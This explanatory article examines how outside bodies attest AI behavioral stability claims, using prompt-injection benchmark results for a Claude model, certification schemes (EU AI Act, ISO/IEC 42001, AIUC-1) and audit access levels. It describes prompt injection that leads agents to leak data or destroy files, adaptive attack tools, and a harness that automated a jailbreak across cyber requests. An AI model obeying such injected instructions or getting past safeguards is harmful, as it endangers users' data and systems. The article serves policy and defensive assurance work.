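# Third-party attestation of AI behavioral stability claims and how it fails

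## What a behavioral stability claim says, and who can vouch for it

Third-party attestation is the practice in which an outside body checks a claim against stated criteria and signs a statement that the claim meets them. It is routine for consumer products, food supply chains and company accounts. AI systems get less of it, as Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point out, although the companies that build and sell them make claims on which buyers rely. One family of these concerns behavior: a company states that a deployed model resists manipulation, or that the model keeps certain safety properties over time and through change. These are behavioral stability claims. (Engineers also use "attestation" for a chip's cryptographic proof of which software it is running. That is hardware attestation, a separate matter.)

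Anthropic made such a claim on September 1, 2026 about its large language model Claude Fable 5.1. The *System Card* (2026), Anthropic's report on the model's tests at release, calls Fable 5.1 the company's "most robust model to date" on an outside benchmark for prompt injection. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in material the model will read during a task, such as an email, and the model obeys it as if it came from the user. A single attempt succeeded 0.1% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded in 1.0% of cases, compared with 9.2% for the best model from any other developer.

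The phrase "most robust" leaves out who was attacking. The benchmark is a fixed set of 1,804 attacks that the security firm Gray Swan chose from submissions to its public competitions because they worked across several models. Anthropic reports scores only for models that were not targets in those competitions, because attackers tailor their attacks to the targets, which then score worse. The 1.0% therefore covers only attacks that people wrote against other models.

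A stronger version of Gray Swan's automated attack tool, which learns from its failures, succeeded far more often. Given 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios, it succeeded in 56.87% of attempts against Fable 5.1 and at least once in 38 of the scenarios. With Anthropic's extra injection detectors switched on, those figures fell to 12.80% and 36. Anthropic objects that this attacker trains on the same scenarios used in the test, which a real attacker could not do. That is a fair reason not to treat 57% as a real-world rate, but it doesn't show that 1.0% is one, and Anthropic itself warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security.

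Claims also tend to lose their conditions as people repeat them. In July 2026 Anthropic's Boris Cherny called an earlier model, Opus 5, "our least prompt injectable model yet" (quoted in Willison, 2026). By September the stronger attacker was succeeding in 90.93% of attempts against Opus 5 without the detectors. Both statements can be true because Cherny didn't specify an attacker or a failure rate.

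### Three claims that run together

The Fable 5.1 example is a resistance claim, meaning that it concerns how well the current model resists manipulation. Claims about jailbreaks are also resistance claims. A jailbreak is a prompt, or a series of them, that gets a model to do something its developer meant it to refuse. Anthropic brought Fable 5 back after a jailbreak had led to US export controls. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that a new classifier, a separate program that screens requests or answers, blocked that technique "in over 99% of cases", a figure that doesn't cover other techniques.

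A persistence claim goes further, stating that the model keeps its safety properties through updates, long use and fine-tuning, which is extra training that adapts a finished model to a narrower purpose. A benchmark score at release cannot establish this. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) records that Fable 5.1 had a successor ten weeks after its system card. Properties also do not all change in the same direction from one version to the next. Fable 5.1 resisted the benchmark's injections better than Fable 5 had, but the same underlying model, tested without its production safeguards, gave undesirable answers to harmful single requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models.

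The easiest claim to overlook is the identity claim, which is that the model customers get is the model somebody tested. Customers get a bundle that includes the weights (the numbers set in training that determine the model's output), a system prompt (standing instructions that the developer or a business places ahead of the conversation), and any classifiers around the model. Fable 5.1's bundle also includes other models. When certain classifiers fire, an older model, usually Opus 4.8, answers instead.

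This substitution made little difference on the injection benchmark, where about half of the coding runs went to Opus 4.8 and attacks succeeded about equally often whichever model answered. Under the stronger coding attacker, however, every successful attack came through Opus 4.8, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered directly led to a break. A cyber classifier had already diverted the other requests, so the ones left may have been easier to withstand. Tests also don't reproduce how often the fallback answers ordinary users. For the earlier Fable 5, the fallback took over in 60% of benchmark runs, while Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) puts it at under 5% of sessions in general use. Runs and sessions are different units, but that does not fully explain the gap.

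Users can at least see those substitutions. In June 2026 Anthropic announced that in a narrow set of cases it would alter requests or steer Fable 5's answers without telling the user. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic dropped the plan within 48 hours of a hostile reaction. People can also dispute which model produced an output. SecurityWeek reports that when a researcher shared what looked like evidence of a Fable 5 jailbreak, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5. Testers can also be mistaken about which configuration they tested. Gray Swan found that runs it had labeled "without thinking" in earlier system cards had used the model's extended reasoning, because a default setting in Anthropic's interface had changed.

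### The parts of a checkable claim

An outsider can check a claim only if it is specific enough to turn out false. A behavioral stability claim needs six parts to be that specific. The table shows them for the Fable 5.1 example, using details that Anthropic gives in the pages around the headline figure.

| Part | What it settles | Fable 5.1 on the injection benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| System and version | Which model, with which safeguards and substitutes | Final snapshot; extended thinking on; standard classifiers on; injection detectors off; older models answer some requests |
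| Property | What counts as a failure | The model follows a hidden instruction to do irreversible harm, such as leaking private data or destroying files |
| Conditions | Which tasks and settings | 37 scenarios in coding, tool use and operating a computer through its graphical interface |
| Assumed attacker | Knowledge, effort and number of tries | Someone who draws on 1,804 known attacks, written against other models, with up to 15 tries |
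| Threshold | The failure rate at which the claim becomes false | None given; the measured rate was 1.0% |
| Period | When the claim starts and what ends it | None given |

The last two rows are empty because Anthropic reported a measurement and promised nothing. Only the developer can fill them. Suppose it chose a threshold of 2% and let the claim lapse at the next change. The claim would then read:

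> Claude Fable 5.1, with standard classifiers on and injection detectors off, will follow a harmful hidden instruction in fewer than 2% of cases, averaged over 37 coding, tool-use and computer-use scenarios, when an attacker has 15 tries drawn from 1,804 known attacks on other models. This claim covers the period from September 1, 2026 until Anthropic next changes the model, its classifiers or its fallback models.

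This sentence is much less attractive than "most robust model to date", but it is more useful to a buyer. For instance, it shows that the overall 1.0% is an average. Attackers with 15 tries succeeded 4.1% of the time in computer-use scenarios and never in tool use, so a company that wants an agent to click through web forms would be relying on a claim that is false for its purpose. The threshold also matters, even when the percentage is small, because an attacker can send one email to a thousand inboxes at almost no cost. If the single-attempt rate of 0.1% carried over to real use, about one in a thousand agents reading that email would follow its instructions.

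### The chain of trust

Once a claim has this form, somebody has to vouch for it. The procedures for doing this are called conformity assessment, and they show whether a product, process or claim meets specified requirements. *Conformity assessment — Vocabulary and general principles* (2020), published by the international standards organizations ISO and IEC, classifies the people who might vouch for a claim by their relation to the thing they assess.

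1. The developer vouches for itself. ISO and IEC call this a declaration. The Fable 5.1 claim is one, even though Gray Swan ran the test, because the statement is Anthropic's. Hiring help does not change the category: work by an outside firm that acts for the developer and under its control still counts as the developer's own.
2. The customer checks. A bank might attack the model itself before buying it, or send a consultant to do so. Regulators acting to protect consumers fall into this group as well, since they represent the interests of users. Customers have every reason to be strict, but most of them see the product only from outside.
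3. An independent assessor checks, one with no tie to the developer and no stake as a user. If satisfied, it issues a certificate.
4. An accreditor checks the assessor. It attests that the assessor is competent, impartial and consistent in a particular kind of work.
5. Accreditors check each other. In peer assessment, representatives of some accreditors examine another against the rules of an agreement they share, and membership in such an agreement helps certificates gain acceptance abroad.

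The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, in *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), divide the same structure into five levels of requirements. Level 5 covers the assessed product and the rules for it. Levels 4 to 2 cover the rules for assessors, from those specific to one sector up to the general classes of work for which they can seek accreditation. Level 1 is the standard for accreditors, ISO/IEC 17011. CEN and CENELEC call accreditation the last level of public control, and beyond it, accreditors are checked only by their peers.

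Each step up this chain gives less direct information about the model. The assessor's certificate covers the model, but the accreditor's covers only the assessor, and an accreditor can be right that a laboratory is competent even when the laboratory is wrong about a particular model. If the laboratory attests to a claim that is untrue, the result is a false pass, and nothing higher in the chain guarantees that anyone will notice it.

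Assessors also do several kinds of work, whose names people often use interchangeably. Testing determines a characteristic by a set procedure. Gray Swan's 1.0% is a test result, which is not a pass or a fail by itself. In an inspection, an inspector examines a particular object and decides, partly by professional judgment, whether it meets requirements. For example, an inspector might confirm that the injection detectors are on in one bank's installation. In an audit, an auditor gathers information and compares it with requirements that the parties fixed beforehand. Audits often cover a process, such as how a developer decides when an update needs fresh tests. Certification is the signed statement that an independent body issues at the end, and it may draw on all of these.

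According to CEN and CENELEC, assessors under the old EU rules expected makers of medical software to submit their whole quality system for examination, because nobody can test software exhaustively. The same reasoning applies at least as strongly to a language model, which accepts any text as input.

### Confirming the past and judging the future

ISO and IEC have a separate standard for bodies that assess claims, ISO/IEC 17029, *Conformity assessment — General principles and requirements for validation and verification bodies* (2019). ISO (2019) lists it as current after a 2025 review. So far it has mainly been used in environmental reporting, such as claims about greenhouse gas emissions, but ISO and IEC name artificial intelligence as a possible new application.

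Under the standard, verification applies to events that have already occurred or results already obtained, and it confirms that the claim is true. Validation applies to an intended future use or a projected outcome, and it confirms only that the claim is plausible. A validator judges whether the assumptions, methods and limits behind a projection are reasonable, and may use simulated evidence. In *validation and verification*, France's national accreditor, Cofrac, describes validation as checking whether a company's stated objectives are achievable, and verification as checking whether it achieved them.

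Behavioral stability claims are partly about the past and partly about the future. "Attackers succeeded in 1.0% of cases on this benchmark" is about the past, and an assessor with the logs could verify it. But the buyer wants to know about next month's attackers, and the rewritten claim above uses the word "will". A persistence claim is mostly projection, because no record exists of how the model behaves after an update that the developer has not yet made. An identity claim is the easiest to verify, since a developer can keep records of which model answered which request, though a promise to keep serving the same model is about the future. An assessor could combine verification and validation in one engagement, which ISO and IEC allow for in *Conformity assessment — Guidelines for validation and verification programmes* (2024).

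Either way, the result is soon out of date. A validation or verification statement reflects the situation when it is issued. It normally has no period of validity, and a later check counts as a new assessment that doesn't affect the first. A certificate, by contrast, covers a defined period, and the certifier can maintain it through surveillance (repeated checks), suspend it or withdraw it. Certification therefore seems better suited to a model that changes every few weeks, but it requires more work from the assessor, who has to keep checking the model. Brundage and colleagues expect that an audit conclusion about an AI system may become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the assumptions behind their findings, and the findings to lapse automatically when one of those assumptions stops being true.

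There are four broad views on who should attest to such claims. Some favor accredited certification, modeled on the EU AI Act or on AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents. Brundage and colleagues favor specialist auditors with access to company records. Others want governments to do the testing, and skeptics doubt that anyone should certify AI behavior yet. They disagree on five points: whether tests can measure resistance to manipulation, whether a certificate remains valid after the model changes, whether assessors stay honest when the assessed company pays them, whether accreditors catch bad assessors, and whether one country should accept another's certificates.

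## The case for accredited certification

The first argument for certification is that it can use existing institutions. Private firms assess lifts, pressure equipment and medical devices for the EU market under common rules, and public accreditors check the firms. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch et al., 2026) explains that each country has a single accreditor, a non-profit body with public authority. Bringing AI into this system would take new criteria and new expertise, but not a new system of oversight.

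The rules for certifiers are also stricter than those for hired testers. Under ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for bodies that certify products, a certifier has to show that its staff are competent for that type of product. It may not design or sell the product, or advise the client on how to pass. The person who evaluated the product may not decide whether to certify it. A security firm that tests a model on the developer's behalf, as Gray Swan did for Fable 5.1, does not have to meet any of these conditions.

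Certifiers also return after the first inspection. Jacobs and colleagues argue that a single inspection of an AI system is inconclusive, because the system may change as it learns and nobody can fully predict a black box from the outside. They want assessors to also examine how the organization would notice and respond to a change in behavior, and then to return and check that it follows its own procedures. Most commercial language models don't learn from their users as they run, but the argument still applies because their developers replace the models, classifiers and fallbacks every few weeks.

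Certification also gives buyers a result they can use. Few purchasing departments can judge a system card, and Schellman (2026), an American audit firm, describes procurement slowing down as each customer does its own risk assessment. A certificate could replace many of those assessments if buyers can see which model version, configuration, property, conditions and period it covers.

Suppose a certifier took the rewritten Fable 5.1 claim and applied the 2% threshold to each type of task instead of the average. It could certify tool use but would have to refuse computer use, where attacks succeeded about twice as often as the threshold allows. A company that wanted an agent to fill in web forms would see that the certificate didn't cover computer use. When Anthropic next changed a classifier, the certifier would repeat the tests or suspend the certificate.

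No scheme yet does all of this for a large language model. The EU AI Act, ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1 each do some of it.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, comes close to writing a behavioral stability claim into law. Article 15 requires "high-risk" systems, a legal category based mainly on a system's purpose, to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. They must also withstand attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting their weaknesses. The provider, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, must ensure that both a persistence claim and a resistance claim hold true.

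Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of robustness but sets no numerical threshold. The EU leaves that to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. Authorities assume that a provider that follows one of these standards meets the legal requirements it covers (the "presumption of conformity"). For prompt injection, a useful standard would have to specify the attacker to test against and a maximum failure rate. Without those, assessors have to decide for themselves what counts as robust enough, and two competent assessors could disagree.

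Article 43 determines who checks compliance. Under the internal control procedure in Annex VI, the provider examines its own quality management system and technical documentation, then declares that the system complies. The developer is vouching for itself, although the law specifies what it must examine. Under Annex VII, the examiner is a notified body, an assessor that a member state has designated to carry out assessments required by EU law.

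Annex VII is the fullest form of certification that any of the three schemes offers. The notified body assesses the AI system's documentation and, separately, the provider's quality management system, which covers how the company designs, tests and monitors its products. It can ask for more tests or run its own. If it has exhausted other reasonable means, it can also get access to the trained model and its parameters. After issuing a certificate, it carries out surveillance, which can include testing the system again. Jacobs and colleagues point out that the quality management system must include monitoring the product while customers use it, so the notified body can check whether the provider would notice a decline.

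A certificate lasts at most four or five years, depending on the type of system, and a substantial modification requires a new assessment. If the system stops meeting the requirements and the provider doesn't fix the problem in time, the notified body must restrict, suspend or withdraw the certificate.

### How few systems need an outside assessor

Most providers will never go through Annex VII. Annex III of the Act lists eight areas of high-risk use, including education, employment and law enforcement. Only biometrics, such as facial recognition, can involve a notified body. In the other seven areas, providers must use internal control. A company that sells a language model agent to screen job applicants will therefore assess itself. A company that sells a coding agent will normally need no conformity assessment, since writing software is not on the list.

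Article 43 also does not cover general-purpose models such as Claude. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) explains that the law regulates those models according to their capabilities, separately from its rules for AI systems. A notified body would not need to sign off on Anthropic's claim of its "most robust model to date" or on a similar claim about another developer's model.

The other way for AI to count as high-risk is through product law. AI that is a safety component of a toy, lift or medical device, or is itself such a product, is high-risk only if product law already requires an outside assessment. Jacobs and colleagues object that this ignores any danger the AI adds. They also found a gap for custom-made medical devices. Most of these need no outside assessment, even when they belong to a high-risk class, so AI safety components in them fall outside the Act's high-risk rules.

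*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, narrowed the product route further. AI that only assists users or improves performance doesn't count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. The regulation also moved machinery to a group of products that the Act's assessment procedures don't directly cover. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into machinery law, to apply by August 2028.

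The amendment also made some assessments more thorough. Several product laws had let an assessor examine a device without auditing the company's quality system. The Commission proposed to require the audit but drop the mandatory checks of the AI system's documentation. Jacobs and colleagues warned that some assessors would then examine only the organization. The final text requires both the audit and the documentation checks, along with later surveillance, when a notified body assesses AI in a product.

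Harmonised standards complicate the case for certification because they give assessors definite criteria to check but also let providers avoid outside assessment. A biometrics provider must use a notified body until a harmonised standard or equivalent Commission specification is available. After that, a provider that applies the standard or specification in full may choose internal control instead. Some product laws contain a similar option, and the amended Act lets manufacturers keep it when they add AI, if they also apply standards that cover the Act's own requirements. The number of outside assessments could therefore fall just as the criteria become good enough to assess against. Article 43 lets the Commission extend the notified-body procedure to the other seven areas, but as of the July amendment it still covered only biometrics.

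Providers don't have to do any of this yet. The European Union has deferred the high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from August 2027 to August 2, 2028 for products, because standards were late and member states were slow to set up the authorities and assessment frameworks. Systems that reach the market before the new dates can stay there without certification, and providers can keep selling units of the same type and model until they significantly change the design.

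The assessors are not ready either. Much of the groundwork is recent. The amending regulation introduced the list of codes that will define which kinds of AI each notified body may assess. It also gives bodies already designated under product laws until January 28, 2028 to apply for designation under the AI Act. In the meantime, they may assess AI in the products they cover if their existing designation included checks of their independence and relevant expertise. The regulation gives no count of notified bodies under the AI Act, which the Commission tracks in a separate public database.

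### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

Companies can already get certified to ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for AI management systems. These are the policies, responsibilities and procedures through which an organization develops or uses AI. A company has to assess the risks of its AI, choose controls to address them, monitor the results and correct what goes wrong. An accredited certifier audits whether the company does so, returns for a surveillance audit at least once a year, and normally repeats the full audit every three years.

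Certifying a company's management system does not certify how its model behaves. The standard sets no maximum failure rate, so a company could hold the certificate and still serve a model that obeys half of all injected instructions, provided it had assessed that risk and dealt with it under its own procedures. Zeltser makes the same distinction between the management system and the agent in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*.

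Even so, the certificate is relevant to persistence claims, which depend on what a company does when it changes a model. For example, more attacks on the model would not have exposed Gray Swan's mislabeled test runs, but an auditor who compared the test records with the interface's settings might have found them.

The auditors' expertise is a weak point. ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems, concerns organizations, and Jacobs and colleagues conclude that a body accredited only under that standard lacks the competence to assess technical systems. The European association of accreditors prefers ISO/IEC 17065 for Annex VII because the work includes examining a product.

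ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds requirements for bodies that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001. Their audit teams must know enough about AI and its risks to judge a client's controls, and the certifiers must follow AI-specific rules on how much time to allow for an audit. These requirements should make it harder for a certifier to send someone who knows only information security checklists. But they don't require the certifier to run adversarial tests on the model, so even a well-qualified team is auditing the company rather than the model.

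### How AIUC-1 works

AIUC-1 covers the behavior that ISO/IEC 42001 leaves out. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that also sells insurance for AI agents, launched it in 2025. An agent in this sense is an AI system that carries out tasks with tools, such as a browser or a customer database. From the accounts that Schellman and Zeltser give, certification works like this:

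1. The vendor decides which agent to certify, and with which tools, data and setting. AIUC-1 has no definition of "AI agent", so the vendor has a lot of discretion here.
2. The vendor picks an auditor from the firms that AIUC has approved. Schellman was the first, in February 2026, and Sensiba, another audit firm, has provisional approval.
3. The auditor collects evidence on more than 50 controls and writes a report. The controls fall into six domains: security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society.
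4. AIUC itself tests the agent. According to Schellman, certification involves thousands of adversarial scenarios based on real incidents.
5. AIUC issues the certificate.
6. AIUC tests the agent again every quarter, and the audit takes place once a year.

In August 2026 the accounting firm KPMG (2026) announced a certificate for its own agent platform, aIQ Capture. The platform went through more than 900 technical tests, including tests for prompt injection, hallucination (the model making things up) and unsafe content. The certificate names a specific product and a property buyers care about, which is more than an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate offers.

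The figure of 900 shows how much testing was done, but a buyer needs to know the failure rate. If an agent passes *n* independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is the *p* for which (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, or roughly 3/*n*. Even if all 900 tests had been prompt injections and none had succeeded, the true rate could be as high as 0.33%, about three times the single-attempt rate that Anthropic reported for Fable 5.1. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% would take about 3,000 tests without a failure. KPMG's tests covered several subjects, so fewer than 900 concerned injection, and the calculation doesn't cover attacks unlike the ones AIUC tried.

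Quarterly retesting is frequent for a certification scheme and is probably this one's best feature, but a model could still be released and replaced between two retests. Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 after ten weeks. Zeltser adds that the certificate reflects only the annual audit, and he advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results. He also advises them to check how the vendor passed the safety and society domains, because documents alone can satisfy some of those controls.

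AIUC also has more roles than an ordinary certifier. It wrote the criteria, runs the tests and issues the certificates. It also approves the auditors, which an outside accreditor would normally do. In an announcement about AIUC-1, "accredited" means that AIUC has accepted the firm.

A partnership with the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) may give the scheme more standing. The AICPA governs SOC 2, a widely used report in which an accountant examines a service company's general controls, such as those over security. Bramwell's *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (October 19, 2026) reports that the two organizations call their joint offering the first comprehensive independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes it as a combination of the two existing schemes.

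This development is attractive to supporters of certification because accountants already work under licensing, ethics rules and peer review. It adds less assurance about model behavior, because SOC 2 doesn't cover risks specific to agents. Evidence on prompt injection would still have to come from AIUC-1, and accountants' independence rules would strengthen that evidence only if they also applied to whoever runs the test attacks.

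### Which part of a claim each certificate covers

The three schemes cover different parts of a behavioral stability claim, but they can look interchangeable in a vendor's marketing, where each may appear as a "certified" badge.

| Certificate | Resistance: does the system withstand manipulation? | Persistence: will it keep its safety properties? | Identity: do customers get the system that was assessed? |
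|---|---|---|---|
| EU notified body, Annex VII | Yes, to an "appropriate" level that standards have yet to define | Partly, through audits of the provider's monitoring and possible retests | Partly, since the certificate refers to a documented system |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | No | Only the company's procedures for managing change | No, though the company's records may help |
| AIUC-1 | Yes, for the chosen agent and AIUC's scenarios | Partly, through quarterly retests | Only if the scope names the model version and configuration |

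Only Annex VII has one assessor examine both the system and the organization, and almost no language model will need that assessment. A vendor can come close by holding both ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1 certificates, as KPMG does, and Zeltser advises buyers to look for both. However, the two certificates may not have the same scope. The ISO/IEC 42001 certificate might cover one division of a company while the AIUC-1 certificate covers an agent from another, and neither certifier has to check that the audited procedures govern the tested agent.

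Accredited certification is weakest on identity, meaning whether the system audited is the one the buyer will use. Many agents run on a model that a different company supplies and updates, so the vendor that holds the certificate may not control the model, which is the most important part. Zeltser tells buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and warns that a scope as vague as "the agent" usually leaves out what the buyer will use.

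### Who is making the argument

Many of the people who argue for certification would gain money or authority from it. Jacobs and colleagues all work for DAkkS, the German accreditor, which would have more assessors to oversee if the law required more outside assessments. They state that the views are their own. Schellman sells ISO/IEC 42001 certification, AIUC-1 audits, SOC reports and attack testing of AI, and promotes the first two as complementary in its announcement. The Journal of Accountancy reports that Goldman Sachs made a majority private-equity investment in the firm, after an earlier deal with Lightyear Capital in 2021. Sensiba also encourages AI companies to pursue ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1 certificates in parallel.

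In July 2025, CPA Canada's *Accountants play a critical role in building trust in AI* (2025) presented a joint paper with the AICPA arguing that their members were especially well placed to provide assurance for AI. The AICPA announced a product with AIUC fifteen months later.

These interests are a reason to sort the arguments by how easily they can be checked. Anyone can compare the complaint about missing quality-system audits with the text of the AI Act. EU legislators also changed the law to require those audits, even though they were otherwise cutting the burden on companies. Schellman's description of AIUC-1 as "the reference standard for AI agents" has no comparable support. Schellman was the scheme's first approved auditor and made the claim on the day it announced its approval.

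## The case for specialist auditors with access to company records

A certificate covers whatever the vendor submits for it. Brundage and colleagues argue that assessors should instead start from the whole company. In January 2026 they proposed "frontier AI auditing", in which outside specialists use non-public information to check a developer's safety and security claims and judge its practices. "Frontier" here means general-purpose AI that is at most about a year behind the best.

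Their main argument is that an assessor can be right about what it examined and still mislead people about the company. They call this an abstraction error. For instance, a developer runs many models at once, including internal versions, partner previews and variants for particular customers, and an assessor may examine the best-behaved one and miss a riskier one. With Fable 5.1, an assessor who looked only at the requests the model answered itself would have missed every success of the stronger coding attacker, because all of them came through the fallback model.

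A developer can also affect the failure rate without changing the weights, by switching on a new tool, relaxing a filter or sending some users to a different model. Components that are safe on their own can be unsafe together. For example, a model that refuses a harmful request in a chat window may still contribute to harm as an agent that chains many tool calls together. Strong controls can also keep the risk low when a model has worrying tendencies, in which case testing the model alone would overstate the risk.

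Security matters for a similar reason. A company may protect its public interface well with classifiers but protect its stored weights badly. A thief who copies the weights doesn't get the classifiers, so any claim that relied on them doesn't hold for the stolen copy. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two frontier companies have had AI research secrets stolen.

They therefore want auditors to examine a company's models, computing hardware and decision-making together. Records of computing use can reveal an undisclosed training run. Records of who approved a release, and what incentives they had, help an auditor decide how far to trust the other documents.

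Few outside assessors had anything like this access at the end of 2025. Most used the same public products as ordinary customers, and those with more access usually worked under confidential contracts and assessed a system once. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates frontier models, got considerably more access for its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI provided the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk. Because some of this was sensitive, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve METR's post. METR disclosed that condition at the top of the post, which helps readers, but an auditor that needs its client's approval to publish does not fully control its report. Brundage and colleagues propose letting a company correct factual errors at set points in the audit and recording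 its objections.

Deep access also creates a security risk. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes an insider at Amazon Web Services who noticed a misconfiguration during a security review and later used it to access Capital One's banking data. The paper also cites a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020.

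The usual precautions are to have auditors work on the company's premises or on monitored devices, and to divide the sensitive material among them. Brundage and colleagues also want test environments that protect the developer's secrets from the auditor and the auditor's from the developer, because a developer that sees the test questions could train its next model on them. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, have tried software for this, but only on small systems that no customer uses.

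### What each level of access could support

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ in how much the auditor sees and how much it has to take on trust. The access at each level limits which behavioral stability claims an auditor could support, although the levels weren't designed around these claims.

| Level | Time and rough cost | Access | Stability claims it could support |
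|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions through an API (the interface that programs use), with their reasoning; classifiers on or off; a few internal documents | Resistance of one version to standard attacks, at the time of the test |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; about $1 million or more | Some of the model's internals; samples of training and test logs; safety documents; staff interviews | Better-tested resistance claims; identity, for the systems sampled |
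| AAL-3, high | Several years; possibly several million dollars a year | All models, including their weights; training data; continuous monitoring; any decision or staff member | Persistence through updates, while the monitoring continues |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; possibly several million dollars a year | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware attestation and short-notice inspections | Identity and persistence, even if the developer is trying to cheat |

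At AAL-1 the auditor runs its own tests and a limited number of attacks but otherwise takes the company's statements largely at face value, so its conclusion has to be narrow. Brundage and colleagues give the example of an auditor who, in three weeks of testing through the API, found no evidence that a system could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. The rewritten Fable 5.1 claim would fit at this level if it dropped the word "will" and covered only the test period. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits.

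An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on evidence it gathers itself. It repeats a sample of the company's tests, which can expose a developer that published only favorable results, and it compares written policies with what staff say they do. It also develops a statistical signature of the audited model and checks whether the deployed model matches. AAL-2 is therefore the first level that could support an identity claim, the kind that certification covers worst. The auditor would still miss problems in systems it didn't sample, and it must assume the company isn't actively deceiving it.

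A persistence claim needs AAL-3, because an auditor has to be watching when the model changes. At this level, the auditor stays for years, automatically monitors the models for drift and undisclosed training, and reviews releases and safety exceptions as they happen. Brundage and colleagues also require that someone other than the audited company fund the audit.

AAL-4 is meant for readers who suspect that the developer will cheat if it can, such as a rival government that wants to confirm compliance with an agreement. Several audit teams would work independently, test the monitoring equipment by attacking it, and offer rewards to whistleblowers.

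Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They thought AAL-2 would be ready by mid-2026, and that AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon. By their timetable, no auditor can yet properly support a persistence claim.

More access helps auditors check some claims more than others. The assurance levels describe how confident an auditor can be that it has seen everything relevant and that the company has told the truth. An auditor with enough access can nearly settle an identity claim. Access helps much less with a resistance claim, because a developer can be completely honest about a model that attackers will break next month. Brundage and colleagues list unknown weaknesses in the best alignment techniques among the uncertainties that remain even at AAL-3.

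### Checking a company against its own promises

An auditor with access to a company's records still needs criteria to judge the company against, and Brundage and colleagues concede that no generally accepted set is detailed enough. Homewood and colleagues instead use promises the company has already made. Many frontier developers publish such promises in a safety framework, which explains how they will keep catastrophic risks at an acceptable level. Twelve companies had one by May 2025. In a compliance review, an outsider examines whether the company does what its framework says. The review does not assess whether the framework is strict enough, which Homewood and colleagues leave to "adequacy reviews".

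The reviewer can turn the framework into a list of controls and check each one. Suppose a framework promises new safety tests whenever a model changes substantially. The reviewer could take the company's release log, look for a test report that predates each major release, and interview the people who decided which changes were too small to require new tests. This would show whether anyone had checked the model's safety properties after past updates, though it would not prove that the model kept them. Interviews can also uncover problems that attacks on the model could not, because staff sometimes tell an outside reviewer about problems they haven't raised with senior managers.

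A review's usefulness depends heavily on how the company sets it up. In the "minimalist" version that Homewood and colleagues describe, one of the Big Four accounting firms reviews organization charts and other documents about the company's intended governance, and the company announces only that a review took place. A buyer would learn almost nothing from this. In the "comprehensive" version, accountants and domain experts examine technical systems as well as documents every 12 months. The company publishes a summary of their report and delays certain releases until it complies in the key areas. Anthropic and the technology company G42 had committed to commissioning compliance reviews by May 2025.

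A developer can pass a compliance review by promising very little. If its framework says only that it will "consider" retesting after an update, it can comply without running any tests. Regular compliance reviews might even encourage developers to write vaguer frameworks, since those are easier to follow.

### What belongs in the test

Records can't replace tests of the model, and testers don't always agree on what they are testing. OpenAI's guidance *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 29, 2026) treats the "harness" as part of the test. This is the software around a model that lets it carry out a task, including its prompts, tools, memory and rules for retrying after a mistake. A model that finishes a long task in one harness may never finish it in another.

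Budget has a similar effect. When the UK AI Security Institute raised the budget in a test of hacking ability from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models process), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. OpenAI concludes that a score like this should count as a lower bound.

Attackers in safeguard tests can also use a harness. The institute's experts found a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 and used Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent, to build a harness that stored the jailbreak pattern and reapplied it at every step. The attack worked across the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied. A tester who typed prompts by hand might have missed how severe the attack could be, and could have supported only a narrower claim about simple prompting. OpenAI therefore recommends testing against the strongest credible attack within a stated budget, though it warns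 that too generous a budget can exaggerate the danger. A behavioral stability claim should include these details in its description of the system and the assumed attacker.

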